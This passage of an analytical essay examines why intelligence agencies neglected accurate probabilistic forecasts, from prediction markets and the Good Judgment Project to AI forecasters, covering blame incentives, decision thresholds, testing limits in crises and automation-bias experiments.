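The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Multiplying the first two percentages in each row gives 0.30, 0.03 and 0.08, which add up to 0.41, and 0.30 / 0.41 is 73%. Ordinary scenario planning would give readers the three stories but not an estimate of how much the withdrawal of artillery should change their minds. The 41% overall chance of a withdrawal is also a forecast that someone can score in March. An AI forecaster could supply estimates for dozens of such signs, and the analysts could adjust any that conflicted with secret reports.

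RAND's approach is easier to adopt because it requires no new system and leaves analysts in charge of their judgments. Its weakness is that analysts can choose to leave forecasts out. The internal prediction market was also optional, and hardly anyone cited it.

### A survey of practitioners

People who work in national security seem more cautious about AI than Ratcliffe or Hegseth. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned more than 100 practitioners, including policymakers, military planners and technical experts, for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The questions covered timelines for advanced AI, the risk of losing control of it, its military uses, intelligence analysis and policy.

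The survey's main result is that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would personally accept. They would not prioritise developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and they preferred a balance between speed and safety that leaned towards caution. They named speed of response as the most significant gap in defences against AI threats, and agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems.

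With about 100 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a narrow majority in these results could be due to chance. A larger sample would not have corrected the bias if the organisers mostly reached people who were already worried, although the foreword presents the sample size as a protection against bias in either direction. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. Nobody can score the respondents' estimates of catastrophe the way IARPA scored forecasts about Berlusconi.

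The finding about testing matters most for forecasting. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who co-wrote the foreword, similarly concludes from the Pentagon's early AI projects that algorithms fail where the data are worst, the testing is weakest and the stakes are highest. An agency that can't run its own tests would have to rely on an AI forecaster's public record, which covers no secret reports and few crises.

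## Why accurate forecasts went unused

An agency could test an AI forecaster, find it accurate and still not use it. Several earlier tools performed well, but few people used them.

| Case | Main user | Sponsor | Evidence of accuracy | Public exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA Bayesian reports, 1970s | Hundreds of readers | CIA director | Correct only about non-events | Little | Use stayed limited |
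| Israeli ministry report, 1975 | Foreign minister | Foreign minister | None | Little | Minister indifferent to the figures |
| Defense Intelligence Agency percentages, 1976 to about 1979 | Pentagon readers | Two senior officials | No consistent tracking | Little | Faded after the sponsors left |
| Canadian assessment unit | Government officials | The unit's managers | Strong (1,514 scored forecasts) | Little before 2014 | Routine for years, later status unclear |
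| Policy Analysis Market, 2001–2003 | None | DARPA | Laboratory trials only | Scandal | Cancelled before opening |
| US internal market, 2010–2020 | Analysts, if they wished | IARPA and another ODNI office | Beat reports as readers understood them (disputed) | Little | Funding lapsed |
| Good Judgment Project, 2011–2015 | No agency | IARPA | Strong | Wide and favourable | Agencies took the training, not the forecasts |
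| Cosmic Bazaar, from 2020 | British officials | Cabinet Office | Unpublished | Some, favourable | Current status unclear |
| INFER and its RAND successor, from 2022 | Analysts and researchers | University of Maryland, then RAND | 298 scored questions, no comparison with analysts | Open site | Closed |
| KGB model, from about 1979 | Politburo | Head of the KGB | None | Secret | Reportedly sent to leaders monthly |
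| CIA task force model, from 1994 | CIA | Vice president and CIA | Caught 18 of 21 onsets, but 93% of alarms were false | Low | Task force still running in 2022 |
| ICEWS, 2007–2018 | Military commands | DARPA, then the Navy | High scores, helped by continuing conflicts | Some criticism | Regular budget, then closure |
| Raven Sentry, about 2019–2021 | US forces in Afghanistan | US forces in Afghanistan | No published error rates | Little | Lost its user at the withdrawal |

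Accuracy explains little of the outcomes in the last column. The KGB's model reached the most powerful readers with no evidence to support it. The Good Judgment Project had excellent evidence, but no agency was waiting for its forecasts. Whether a tool had a committed user explains the outcomes better, though not perfectly. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, commissioned a report himself and was unmoved by its numbers.

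The thirteen cases differ in too many ways to separate one cause from another. They are also all cases that someone wrote about, so a tool that works well on a classified network without publicity would not be among them. The most useful comparison would be a case in which a senior official asked for forecasts that already had a strong record, but no such case is public.

### Twenty-five interviews

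To find out why the forecasts went unused, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people with first-hand knowledge of the internal market or the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The interviews took place between June 2021 and May 2022. Interviewees had spent a median of 12 years in government, in posts ranging from regional analyst to national security adviser. The researchers took five possible explanations from earlier work on technology, risk and bureaucracy, and counted how many interviewees gave an answer that fitted each.

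| Explanation | Share | Interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | 15 | Analysts gain nothing by citing the forecasts, and no office has the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | 14 | Decision-makers can't act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | 12 | Few people know the tools' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | 2 | Busy analysts have no time for a new platform |
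| Opacity | 8% | 2 | People distrust a method they can't follow |

One analyst had assumed the market's traders were bored colleagues without "an actual job". Another interviewee speculated that middle managers feared a record of their errors. Most of those who mentioned lack of interest thought one powerful champion could overcome it. One of them reasoned that if a few crowd forecasts appeared in the President's Daily Brief, other offices would want the same attention. Another thought a few stories about forecasts that had changed a decision would persuade more analysts than any study of accuracy.

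The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers' key question was how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, and they used the answers to explain why old ones had failed. Someone who says that a programme needs a powerful sponsor may only be giving general advice about Washington. The difference between 60% and 48% is three people, so the study can't rank the top three explanations, but the gap between those three and the other two is far too large to be chance.

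The low figure for opacity also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. The researchers classify this as lack of interest, but it is at least as much a complaint about opacity. They also acknowledge that people might have complained more about using and interpreting the tools if more of them had tried the tools.

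Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through forecasting projects and academic contacts. They acknowledge that these people are probably not typical of intelligence staff, but say it is unclear how this would bias the answers. People who believe in a tool tend to blame others when it fails, so the interviewees may have done the same. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, by a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, calls the emphasis on politics and ignorance "self-serving on the part of the forecasting community".

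### Who takes the blame

Fear of a record of mistakes makes sense given who would be held responsible for them. For example, an analyst may have to decide whether to accept a tool's forecast of an attack.

| | The forecast proves right | The forecast proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst follows it** | Nobody takes the blame, and the tool gets much of the credit | The analyst takes the blame for trusting a number she couldn't explain |
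| **Analyst overrides it** | The analyst takes the blame for ignoring a warning on file | Nobody takes the blame, and few people remember |

If the tool is right 80% of the time, an analyst who has its forecast on file will be blamed in 20% of cases if she follows it and in 80% if she overrides it, so following it is safer. But not looking at the forecast can be safer still, even if she believes the tool is accurate. She will still be wrong sometimes, but she will have used methods her agency approves of, and there will be no record that she had a better answer.

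Fifteen of the 25 people whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed favoured requiring analysts to mention a crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. One opponent expected analysts to treat this as a formality.

Whole agencies face the same problem, which Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. Critics said the agencies had failed to connect the dots before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then said they had connected too many when the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction. An agency can answer either complaint by changing how readily it raises the alarm, but missing fewer threats this way means raising more false alarms, and vice versa.

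Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 suspicious situations are real threats. An agency that warns on weak evidence might catch 9 of them and raise 36 false alarms. After critics blame it for the false alarms, it demands stronger evidence, catches 6 threats and raises 9 false alarms. On the standard statistical model of detection, its ability to tell threats from harmless situations has not changed. To catch 9 threats with only 9 false alarms, the agency would have to forecast more accurately, and the criticism does not help it do that.

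Once people know what happened, they exaggerate how foreseeable it was and judge a decision by its result rather than the reasoning behind it, so a 20% forecast looks like a mistake if the event occurs. Tetlock and Mellers think vague language is a sensible defence for an agency judged this way. They invent an estimate that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its present policy, although a new leader raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts". Its writer could claim foresight whether North Korea attacked Seoul, reformed its economy or did nothing new.

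The agencies give three other reasons for avoiding numbers: numbers would suggest more rigour than analysts intend, judgments are uncertain, and probabilities don't apply to unique events. Tetlock and Mellers reject the first two because a reader of "quite possible" can't tell whether the writer means 10% or 70%. They take the third more seriously, since a single outcome can't prove a forecast wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. They propose scoring many forecasts together, even if the events have little in common.

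Politicians might not welcome accuracy scores, because vague estimates spare them from having to choose between missing threats and raising false alarms. The Brier score gives a missed threat and an equally confident false alarm the same penalty, so Tetlock and Mellers suggest letting elected officials decide how much more heavily to penalize a miss. But few politicians would admit to accepting any risk of missing a radiological bomb in an American city. Refusing all such risk, taken literally, would mean accepting unlimited false alarms.

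Agencies often hold analysts accountable more for following procedures than for being accurate, according to a summary of Tetlock and Mellers's work in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011). The agencies assume that good procedure produces accurate judgments, which they could test by checking whether the analysts whom managers rate highly for procedure also forecast better. Until they do, an analyst who relies on an unfamiliar tool risks being faulted for departing from procedure and gets no credit for any gain in accuracy, because nobody measures it.

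### When 20% and 40% lead to different choices

One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Forecasters can tell the two apart, since Friedman and colleagues found that much finer distinctions carried information. Whether the difference matters to an official depends on the consequences of each option.

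Suppose an official can pay a cost *C* to avoid a loss *L*. Acting costs *C* whatever happens. Waiting costs *L* if the event happens, which is *pL* on average when its probability is *p*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*.

An official should act if the probability of the predicted event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. For example, an ambassador considering whether to evacuate an embassy might put the loss from being caught in an attack at 100 (an invented figure).

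| Cost of evacuating | Threshold | Choice at 20% | Choice at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Evacuate | Evacuate |
| 30 | 30% | Stay | Evacuate |
| 60 | 60% | Stay | Stay |

Raising the forecast from 20% to 40% changes the choice only in the middle row. In that row, if the true chance is 40%, an ambassador who still believes it is 20% will stay and face an average loss of 40, compared with a loss of 30 from evacuating.

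If the thresholds for different decisions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, this revision changes one choice in five. The interviewee is right that most choices stay the same, but one in five is not rare. The threshold can also be very low when the possible loss is enormous. A precaution that costs $2 and prevents a $100 loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 2%, so a change from 1% to 4% reverses the decision, even though the official American vocabulary labels both "almost no chance".

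The same rule puts a value on accuracy. Set the avoidable loss at 1, and suppose an official acts whenever the forecast *q* is above the threshold. Averaged over evenly spread thresholds, the total expense is

- *q*² / 2 if the event doesn't happen
- (1 − *q*)² / 2 + 1/2 if it does.

In both cases this is half the squared gap between forecast and outcome, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the forecast. Reducing the Brier score by 0.10 therefore saves an average of 5% of the loss at stake.

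In Mandel's reanalysis, the internal market's Brier score was 0.064 better than that of the reports as readers understood them. An official using the market instead of the reports would therefore have saved about 3% of the loss at stake in each decision. Compared with the forecasts readers made before they opened the reports, the market would have saved 0.3%. With $1 billion at stake, the savings would be $32 million and $3 million. Either amount would pay for a lot of forecasting, but the official would save it only if the decision depended on the event in the question and the official followed the rule.

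Officials can't easily measure lives and alliances on one scale, and they can often wait for more information or choose a half-measure. Many actions also improve the odds without removing the danger. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that this did not address whether the improvement was large enough to justify the deployment. If success is worth 100 and the deployment costs 15, raising the chance of success from 30% to 40% is not worthwhile, but raising it to 50% is. Obama needed some idea of the size of the improvement, which the phrase "best prospect" did not give him.

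### Numbers and words in experiments

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also tested how security professionals respond to numbers. Their 407 participants were students at two advanced military education programmes. Most were American officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence and other agencies.

In the first experiment, 208 participants considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents, and the other 199 considered only the rescue. Some participants in each group saw the odds in words and others saw percentages. The experiment found no sign that percentages emboldened participants, an effect that opponents of numbers have long feared because percentages look scientific. In the group of 199, average support for the rescue was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with percentages. Support for waiting for more information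 was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages.

This caution may be specific to the rescue. Among the 208 who considered all three plans, percentages made almost no difference overall, and support fell clearly in only one of nine versions, again a hostage rescue. That story gave a 65% chance that the hostages were in the building and, if they were, an 80% chance of getting them out alive. The overall chance of rescuing them was therefore 52%, and they would almost certainly die if the raid failed. People who read "likely" and "very likely" instead couldn't calculate the overall chance, so they may have thought the plan safer than it was. The researchers leave open whether the caution came from careful thought or from a dislike of deciding by numbers.

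In the second experiment, the 208 officials estimated probabilities themselves. Thirty of the 35 questions concerned facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five concerned the future. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven set terms, even after the researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same scale. Other conversion methods gave gaps of 6–11%. Estimates given as percentages were more extreme, averaging 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those given in words. Much of the loss in accuracy came from the worst forecasters, and the two methods did not differ significantly among the better half.

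This result supports the agencies' reluctance more than advocates of numerical forecasts usually admit. Ordering analysts to write percentages, without training them or scoring their forecasts, could make their analysis less accurate. But the problem may be easy to reduce. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The result also doesn't count against crowd forecasts, because a formula can use forecasters' past results to correct for overconfidence.

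Officials chose differently in the first experiment's rescue story when shown percentages, which is some evidence against the claim that decision-makers have no interest in probabilities. However, reading a short story for an experiment takes little effort, while a busy official has to decide whether to read a forecast at all.

### Who may speak for an agency

A forecast also needs someone with the authority to issue it. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who worked in the White House under Joe Biden and Donald Trump, criticises a CIA note on China that the White House released in July 2026. The note had none of what Curlee describes as the marks of an accountable intelligence report: a date, a serial number, the office that wrote it, a description of its sources and the standard terms for likelihood.

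A market price has a date but no author and no description of its sources. If a minister asks who is responsible for a figure of 63%, officials can only answer that it came from trades by several hundred people. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed called the method "disruptive" because it gives senior and junior analysts equal weight. An agency can supply an author by having an analyst adopt the figure and sign the report, but she takes the blame if it proves wrong.

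Signing an unwelcome judgment became riskier in 2025. Early that year the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The Council found no coordination between the government and the gang, which contradicted the administration's grounds for deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law. Curlee, who sent the Council the request, writes that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed the Council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding.

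In May, a week after the declassified memo came out, Gabbard dismissed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience. Gabbard's office said, without giving examples, that both opposed Trump (Klepper, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*, 2025). Officials also said that whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda (Colorado Politics, *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council*, 2025).

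In August 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Trump had been angry about the agency's first assessment of the damage from American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press (*Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran*, 2025). The same month, Gabbard revoked 37 people's security clearances in a post on X that accused them of politicizing intelligence. One of them, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, learned of it from a friend's email and a year later still did not know what he had supposedly done (Hannah, *Purged by Tweet*, 2026).

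The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and its case has some merit. Curlee, one of its sharpest critics, accepts that a CIA review found real problems in the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The assessment was rushed and included a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. But she notes that a bipartisan Senate committee had endorsed it, and argues that public denunciations and revoked clearances were unnecessary for a legitimate review.

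These dismissals came too late to explain why the internal market lapsed or why nobody used the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, but they do affect whether analysts will put unwelcome probabilities in writing from now on. Tetlock and Mellers hoped that neutral scoring would reduce suspicions of political bias, and scoring hundreds of forecasts might show that an office isn't biased. But it could not settle a dispute over one memo, and a director looking for a pretext could cite any 80% forecast that failed. They recognised that some politicians may use intelligence when in power and attack it when out of power, but replied that even these politicians have to pretend to care about the truth. That pretence does little to protect an analyst.

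ODNI, the office best placed to run a forecasting service, has also shrunk. When Samotin and colleagues asked where crowd forecasting belonged, ten interviewees named ODNI and eight named the Council. In June 2026, under its acting director, Bill Pulte, ODNI fired six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. A source told CBS News that they had no tasks or outdated ones. In July, Pulte announced a 30% staff cut (DiMolfetta, 2026). Even if ODNI was overstaffed, a smaller office will find it harder to take on a service that it let lapse when it was larger.

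### The case that neglect was reasonable

Blame, budgets and politics would matter less if the forecasts had been indispensable. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* argues that they rarely are. Its author often meets leaders who are eager to set up a market or tournament, and nearly always advises them not to. If even well-informed enthusiasts are advised against these projects, ignorance and stubbornness can't fully explain why forecasts go unused.

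Tetlock's trade-off between rigour and relevance is part of the problem, and the essay attributes it to the players. A forecasting contest is a game, and people will keep playing only if the questions are fair and simple, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a given date. Organisers who ask such questions to keep players get more accurate forecasts about less important things. A platform also produces forecasts only for questions someone thinks to ask, while an agency most needs warning of dangers nobody has thought of.

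The essay argues that tournaments reveal more about the forecasters than about the world. During the covid-19 pandemic, the author's superforecaster friends reached useful conclusions early about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. They shared most of these in private briefings, group chats and Twitter posts rather than on forecasting platforms. An agency that accepted this argument would use a tournament to find good forecasters and then ask them to write.

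The author also warns that such projects normally cost at least six figures and that most people don't enjoy forecasting. These problems matter less for an intelligence service than for a company. The author concedes that an organisation with 100,000 staff needs only the hundred or so most interested, and the American internal market had several hundred regular participants. The author was developing an alternative, in which a small panel of proven forecasters writes a briefing on one large topic, and so had something to gain from the criticism.

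The staff time spent on the internal market could be used to argue for keeping it or closing it. If each of its estimated 190,000 forecasts took ten minutes, traders spent about 32,000 hours, or roughly 18 working years. Over the market's ten-year life, that is fewer than two full-time analysts, which is very little for the American agencies. But only 10 to 20 reports are thought to have cited the market, so each took about one to two working years of forecasting, not counting the time of the people who wrote and settled the questions. A manager who saw those figures could reasonably have closed the market, unless the forecasts also influenced analysts who didn't cite them.

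Readers' reactions over half a century also support the sceptics. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that the market's forecasts generally seemed "interesting, but not immediately relevant". Kissinger had found his trial papers interesting in the 1970s, and Allon used the same word for his report. One agency's budget or rules do not easily explain why such different people responded with the same polite interest.

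Officials had the most reason to ignore tools that offered little they could use. The CIA's Bayesian reports were at least three days old when readers got them, and the Policy Analysis Market had no track record. Ignoring the Good Judgment Project's forecasts is harder to defend, because an agency could have tried them in a few reports at very little cost.

The American agencies did not score their own estimates, so even those with good reasons to neglect machine forecasts had no figures to support those reasons. Friedman (2014) notes in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* that the agencies nonetheless complain of getting too little credit for their performance. An agency that doesn't know how often its own judgments are wrong can't tell how much it would gain from a more accurate tool.

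An agency could test the claim that better probabilities rarely change decisions with little extra work. Before showing officials a forecast, it would ask them at what probability they would act, and record the answer. Later it would count how often the tool's forecast and the analysts' estimate had fallen on opposite sides of that threshold. The claim would hold for most of these tools if this happened in only one decision in a hundred. If it happened in one in five, and the tool was usually on the correct side, ignoring its forecasts would be very hard to defend.

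## What the cases predict for AI forecasts in a crisis

AI forecasters remove most of the practical obstacles that earlier tools faced, but they leave the institutional obstacles largely in place and add some new ones.

| Barrier | Where it appeared | With AI forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people with time to forecast | US internal market | Much lower |
| Slow answers | CIA Bayesian reports | Much lower |
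| Officials can't ask about their own plans | Cosmic Bazaar | Lower on a closed network |
| Offence at betting on deaths | Policy Analysis Market | Gone |
| Forecasts come without reasons | US internal market | Lower, though the reasons may mislead |
| No office owns the service | US internal market | Slightly lower |
| Doubts about accuracy | Good Judgment Project | Lower for routine questions, not for crises |
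| Little interest in probabilities | Israel's foreign minister | Unchanged |
| Blame for a wrong forecast | US intelligence analysts | Unchanged or higher |
| Distrust of a method nobody can follow | A rare complaint about crowds | Higher |
| Planted information | Policy Analysis Market | Higher |

AI forecasts change cost and speed the most. According to Astral Codex Ten, a human superforecasting team costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per question, while the AI system tried there cost $8 and took five minutes. At that price and speed, an official can reword a question and ask it again, or ask it about twenty countries in an afternoon.

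Privacy may matter more. Officials couldn't ask Cosmic Bazaar about their own plans without revealing them to its users. If they ask a model on a closed government network, they reveal their plans only to people who can read the logs. But questions about plans are usually conditional, and AI forecasters have done worse on conditional questions.

Astral Codex Ten also expects people to accept a forecast such as "11%" more readily from a machine than from a person, because science fiction has taught them that machines think that way. But the same essay contains a counterexample. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, a cause the blogger's own movement was funding. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside the range where such systems are reliable, and admitted that this was "a bad look".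 He may be right, but a minister defending a policy can always give the same excuse for dismissing a forecast.

Ownership is a slightly smaller barrier for AI forecasts, because agencies already buy language models for other work and can get forecasting as an added feature. But then nobody has the job of scoring the forecasts. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues for their OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security* (2026), that the present situation is like a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. He said AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

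Analysts may face more blame for following an AI forecast than for following the internal market. An analyst who followed the market was at least deferring to several hundred cleared colleagues, whereas one who makes a mistake by trusting a chatbot looks lazy. Ignoring the AI forecaster is also riskier than ignoring the market was, since investigators can ask why nobody spent $8 to consult it. Analysts will probably protect themselves by consulting the AI forecaster and mentioning it only when it agrees with them.

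Only two of the 25 people whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed complained that crowd forecasts were opaque. Most people can imagine what a crowd does, and a manager can telephone some of its members. An AI forecaster's written reasons may not explain how it reached its forecast, and its supplier may replace the model next month, leaving the agency with an accuracy record for a system it no longer has. Harford says the process of forecasting is often as valuable as the result, because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. Analysts who rely on an AI's forecast lose that benefit unless they write down their own forecasts first.

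### How many crises would it take?

Speed matters most in a crisis, when leaders may have only hours to decide. But an AI forecaster's track record is least useful then, because there are few comparable past events, an opponent may be shaping the news, and the forecast itself may change what happens. Pruet and colleagues, whose employer sells AI models, list AI's performance under deception and tight time limits as an open question.

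The first problem is the shortage of past events, which makes it hard to tell which AI forecasts are accurate. If two AI forecasters follow the same series of crises, and in each one the first gives a 1% chance of war within a month and the second gives 5%, an agency would need to see many crises end before it could tell which forecaster was right, even if one of them was.

If each crisis independently leads to war with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* wars in *n* crises is

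C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* crises out of *n*. A hundred crises should produce about one war if the first forecaster is right and about five if the second is. Luck blurs the difference. If the agency sides with the second forecaster whenever it sees three or more wars, it will be wrong 8% of the time when the true rate is 1% and 12% of the time when it is 5%.

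To get both error rates down to 5%, the agency needs 181 crises, and should side with the second forecaster if at least five end in war:

- at a true rate of 1%, five or more wars happen by chance 3.6% of the time
- at a true rate of 5%, four or fewer happen 4.9% of the time.

At ten crises a year, that takes 18 years. It would take longer in practice, because crises in the same region tend to have similar outcomes and the supplier will have replaced the model many times by then. Ranking forecasters by Brier score would hardly help either, because the scores would be so close. If the true rate is 5%, a forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0475 and a forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0491. Yet under the cost–loss rule, the difference between 1% and 5% can reverse a decision.

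More common events are much easier to test on. An agency needs only 13 questions to tell a 10% forecaster from a 50% one with the same error rates, even though the probabilities again differ by a factor of five. It could therefore test an AI forecaster on steps that often precede a war, such as a government recalling its ambassador, calling up reservists or closing its airspace. If a system fails those tests, its 1% forecasts deserve no trust. But passing them would not show that it can forecast the last step, which is usually a leader's decision. The models that Li and colleagues tested on the Iran war were weaker on governments' choices than on economic consequences.

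Planted stories could also mislead a system with a good record from quiet months, because an opponent will save them for a crisis. Balakrishnan and colleagues call detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted data a critical technical challenge for AI warning systems.

### When the warning changes the outcome

On 5 October 1973, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, even though the head of military intelligence thought war extremely unlikely (INSS, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). Calling up the reserves was harder. According to *Interlude Complacent Alert*, a study of Israel's preparations, there was fear that total mobilisation would lead to escalation, and the army proposed mobilising the reserves too late. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, adds that mobilising would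 have damaged the economy.

A hypothetical case shows why such a warning is hard to score. An AI forecaster correctly estimates a 30% chance that a neighbour will attack within a week if nothing changes. The government then mobilises. Mobilising has a two-in-three chance of deterring a planned attack, but also a one-in-ten chance of frightening a peaceful neighbour into striking first.

| | Neighbour was planning to attack | Neighbour was not | Total |
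|---|---|---|---|
| Attack after mobilisation | 10% | 7% | 17% |
| No attack after mobilisation | 20% | 63% | 83% |

Mobilising was the right choice because it cut the chance of war from 30% to 17%. If no attack comes, the 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), while a complacent rival who said 5% gets 0.0025. But in 20 of every 83 such cases, peace held only because the government mobilised. If the attack does come, the forecast scores 0.49 and an alarmist who said 90% scores 0.01. In 7 of every 17 of those wars, the alarmist seems right only because the mobilisation caused the attack.

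Scoring more cases doesn't fix this problem. Over many such crises, the accurate 30% forecast has an average score of 0.158, which is worse than the 0.141 for a forecast of 17%. Yet the 17% forecast would have led to more wars, because a government that mobilises only when the forecast is above 20% would not have mobilised and would have faced the full 30% risk.

A partial remedy is to record two forecasts before the decision, here a 30% chance of war if the government waits and 17% if it mobilises, and to score only the one whose condition comes true. The other forecast stays untested and, as with the Policy Analysis Market's conditional prices, the cases in which governments wait are never quite like those in which they mobilise. The choice may also depend on how often mobilisation provokes neighbours that would otherwise have stayed at peace. In this example, mobilisation makes war more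 likely if that rate exceeds about 29%. An Israeli minister in 1973 would have needed an estimate of that rate, which no database contains.

Ikani would instead judge a warning by whether its analysis was right, whether it reached the people in charge and whether they took it seriously. By that standard, the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine succeeded, although the invasion went ahead. This standard is fairer to a warning that deters an attack, but only if evidence of the enemy's plans eventually comes out, which can take decades.

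The problem is worse if both sides use AI forecasters, because each side's precautions can raise the other's forecast. Suppose each system treats the other side's precautions as three times as likely before an attack as at other times. A 5% chance of attack becomes 14% after one round of precautions and 32% after a second, even though both sides are only reacting. If the precautions are only reactions, the likelihood ratio should be close to 1, not 3. The KGB's RYaN reports produced a similar feedback loop.

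### Ignoring the machine or trusting it too much

Officials could ignore a good AI forecast or rely too heavily on a bad one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, took advice from AI in a military task.

Participants had to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct.

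People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after advice from AI depended on how much they already knew about AI. The table gives the estimated switching rate for people at the bottom of each scale, at the point where switching peaked, and at the top.

| Measure | Lowest | Peak | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
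| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as showing that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are more selective. The curve doesn't quite show this, because it counts switches to good and bad advice alike. But among people who had done poorly during practice, those with more AI background were better at choosing which advice to take. The evidence is weakest at the top of the scale, since only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

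Good accuracy scores may also do little to win over doubters. People with above-average trust in AI followed the well-tested algorithm more often than the untested one, but the testing made much less difference to people with below-average trust.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice about one of the easier aircraft, an estimated 8.3% of cadets switched to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2% of the comparison group. These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores and AI background. Training may explain the gap, but so may the army's selection of cadets or the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT was released.

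The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that neglect is far more common than over-reliance. That figure is doubtful because it probably includes many people who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they should have received AI advice of any kind (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

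In real accidents, crews have both relied on automated systems and overridden them. In 2003, crews who routinely left Patriot missile batteries on their automatic settings were involved in two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the airliner down.

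Neither experiment involved forecasts, which are harder to check. A cadet who doubts the machine can look at the wing again, but an official who doubts a 30% chance of war cannot check it that way. Outside a crisis, officials are more likely to neglect forecasts, as happened with the internal market.

Officials are more likely to over-rely on an AI forecast in a crisis, because time is short and a polished answer is available, as with the false report about the Chinese ship. An office could easily ignore an AI forecaster for years and then rely on it in a crisis, when its track record is least informative.

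### Brenner's case against the oracle

In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, argues that even the most capable AI will not end strategic surprise. He first points to problems with the data. Spies still struggle to collect intelligence on countries such as North Korea, classification rules keep information apart, and AI itself is producing large numbers of convincing fakes.

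The limited data available come from the past. In 1962 the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Analysts had no photographs, and because Moscow had never put offensive missiles in such a place before, they concluded that there were none in Cuba. Brenner thinks a system trained on history would tend to make the same mistake. He also cites Handel's paradox, which holds that the riskier an attack looks, the less its victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. Governments also react to one another's moves, whereas the weather isn't affected by how people prepare for it.

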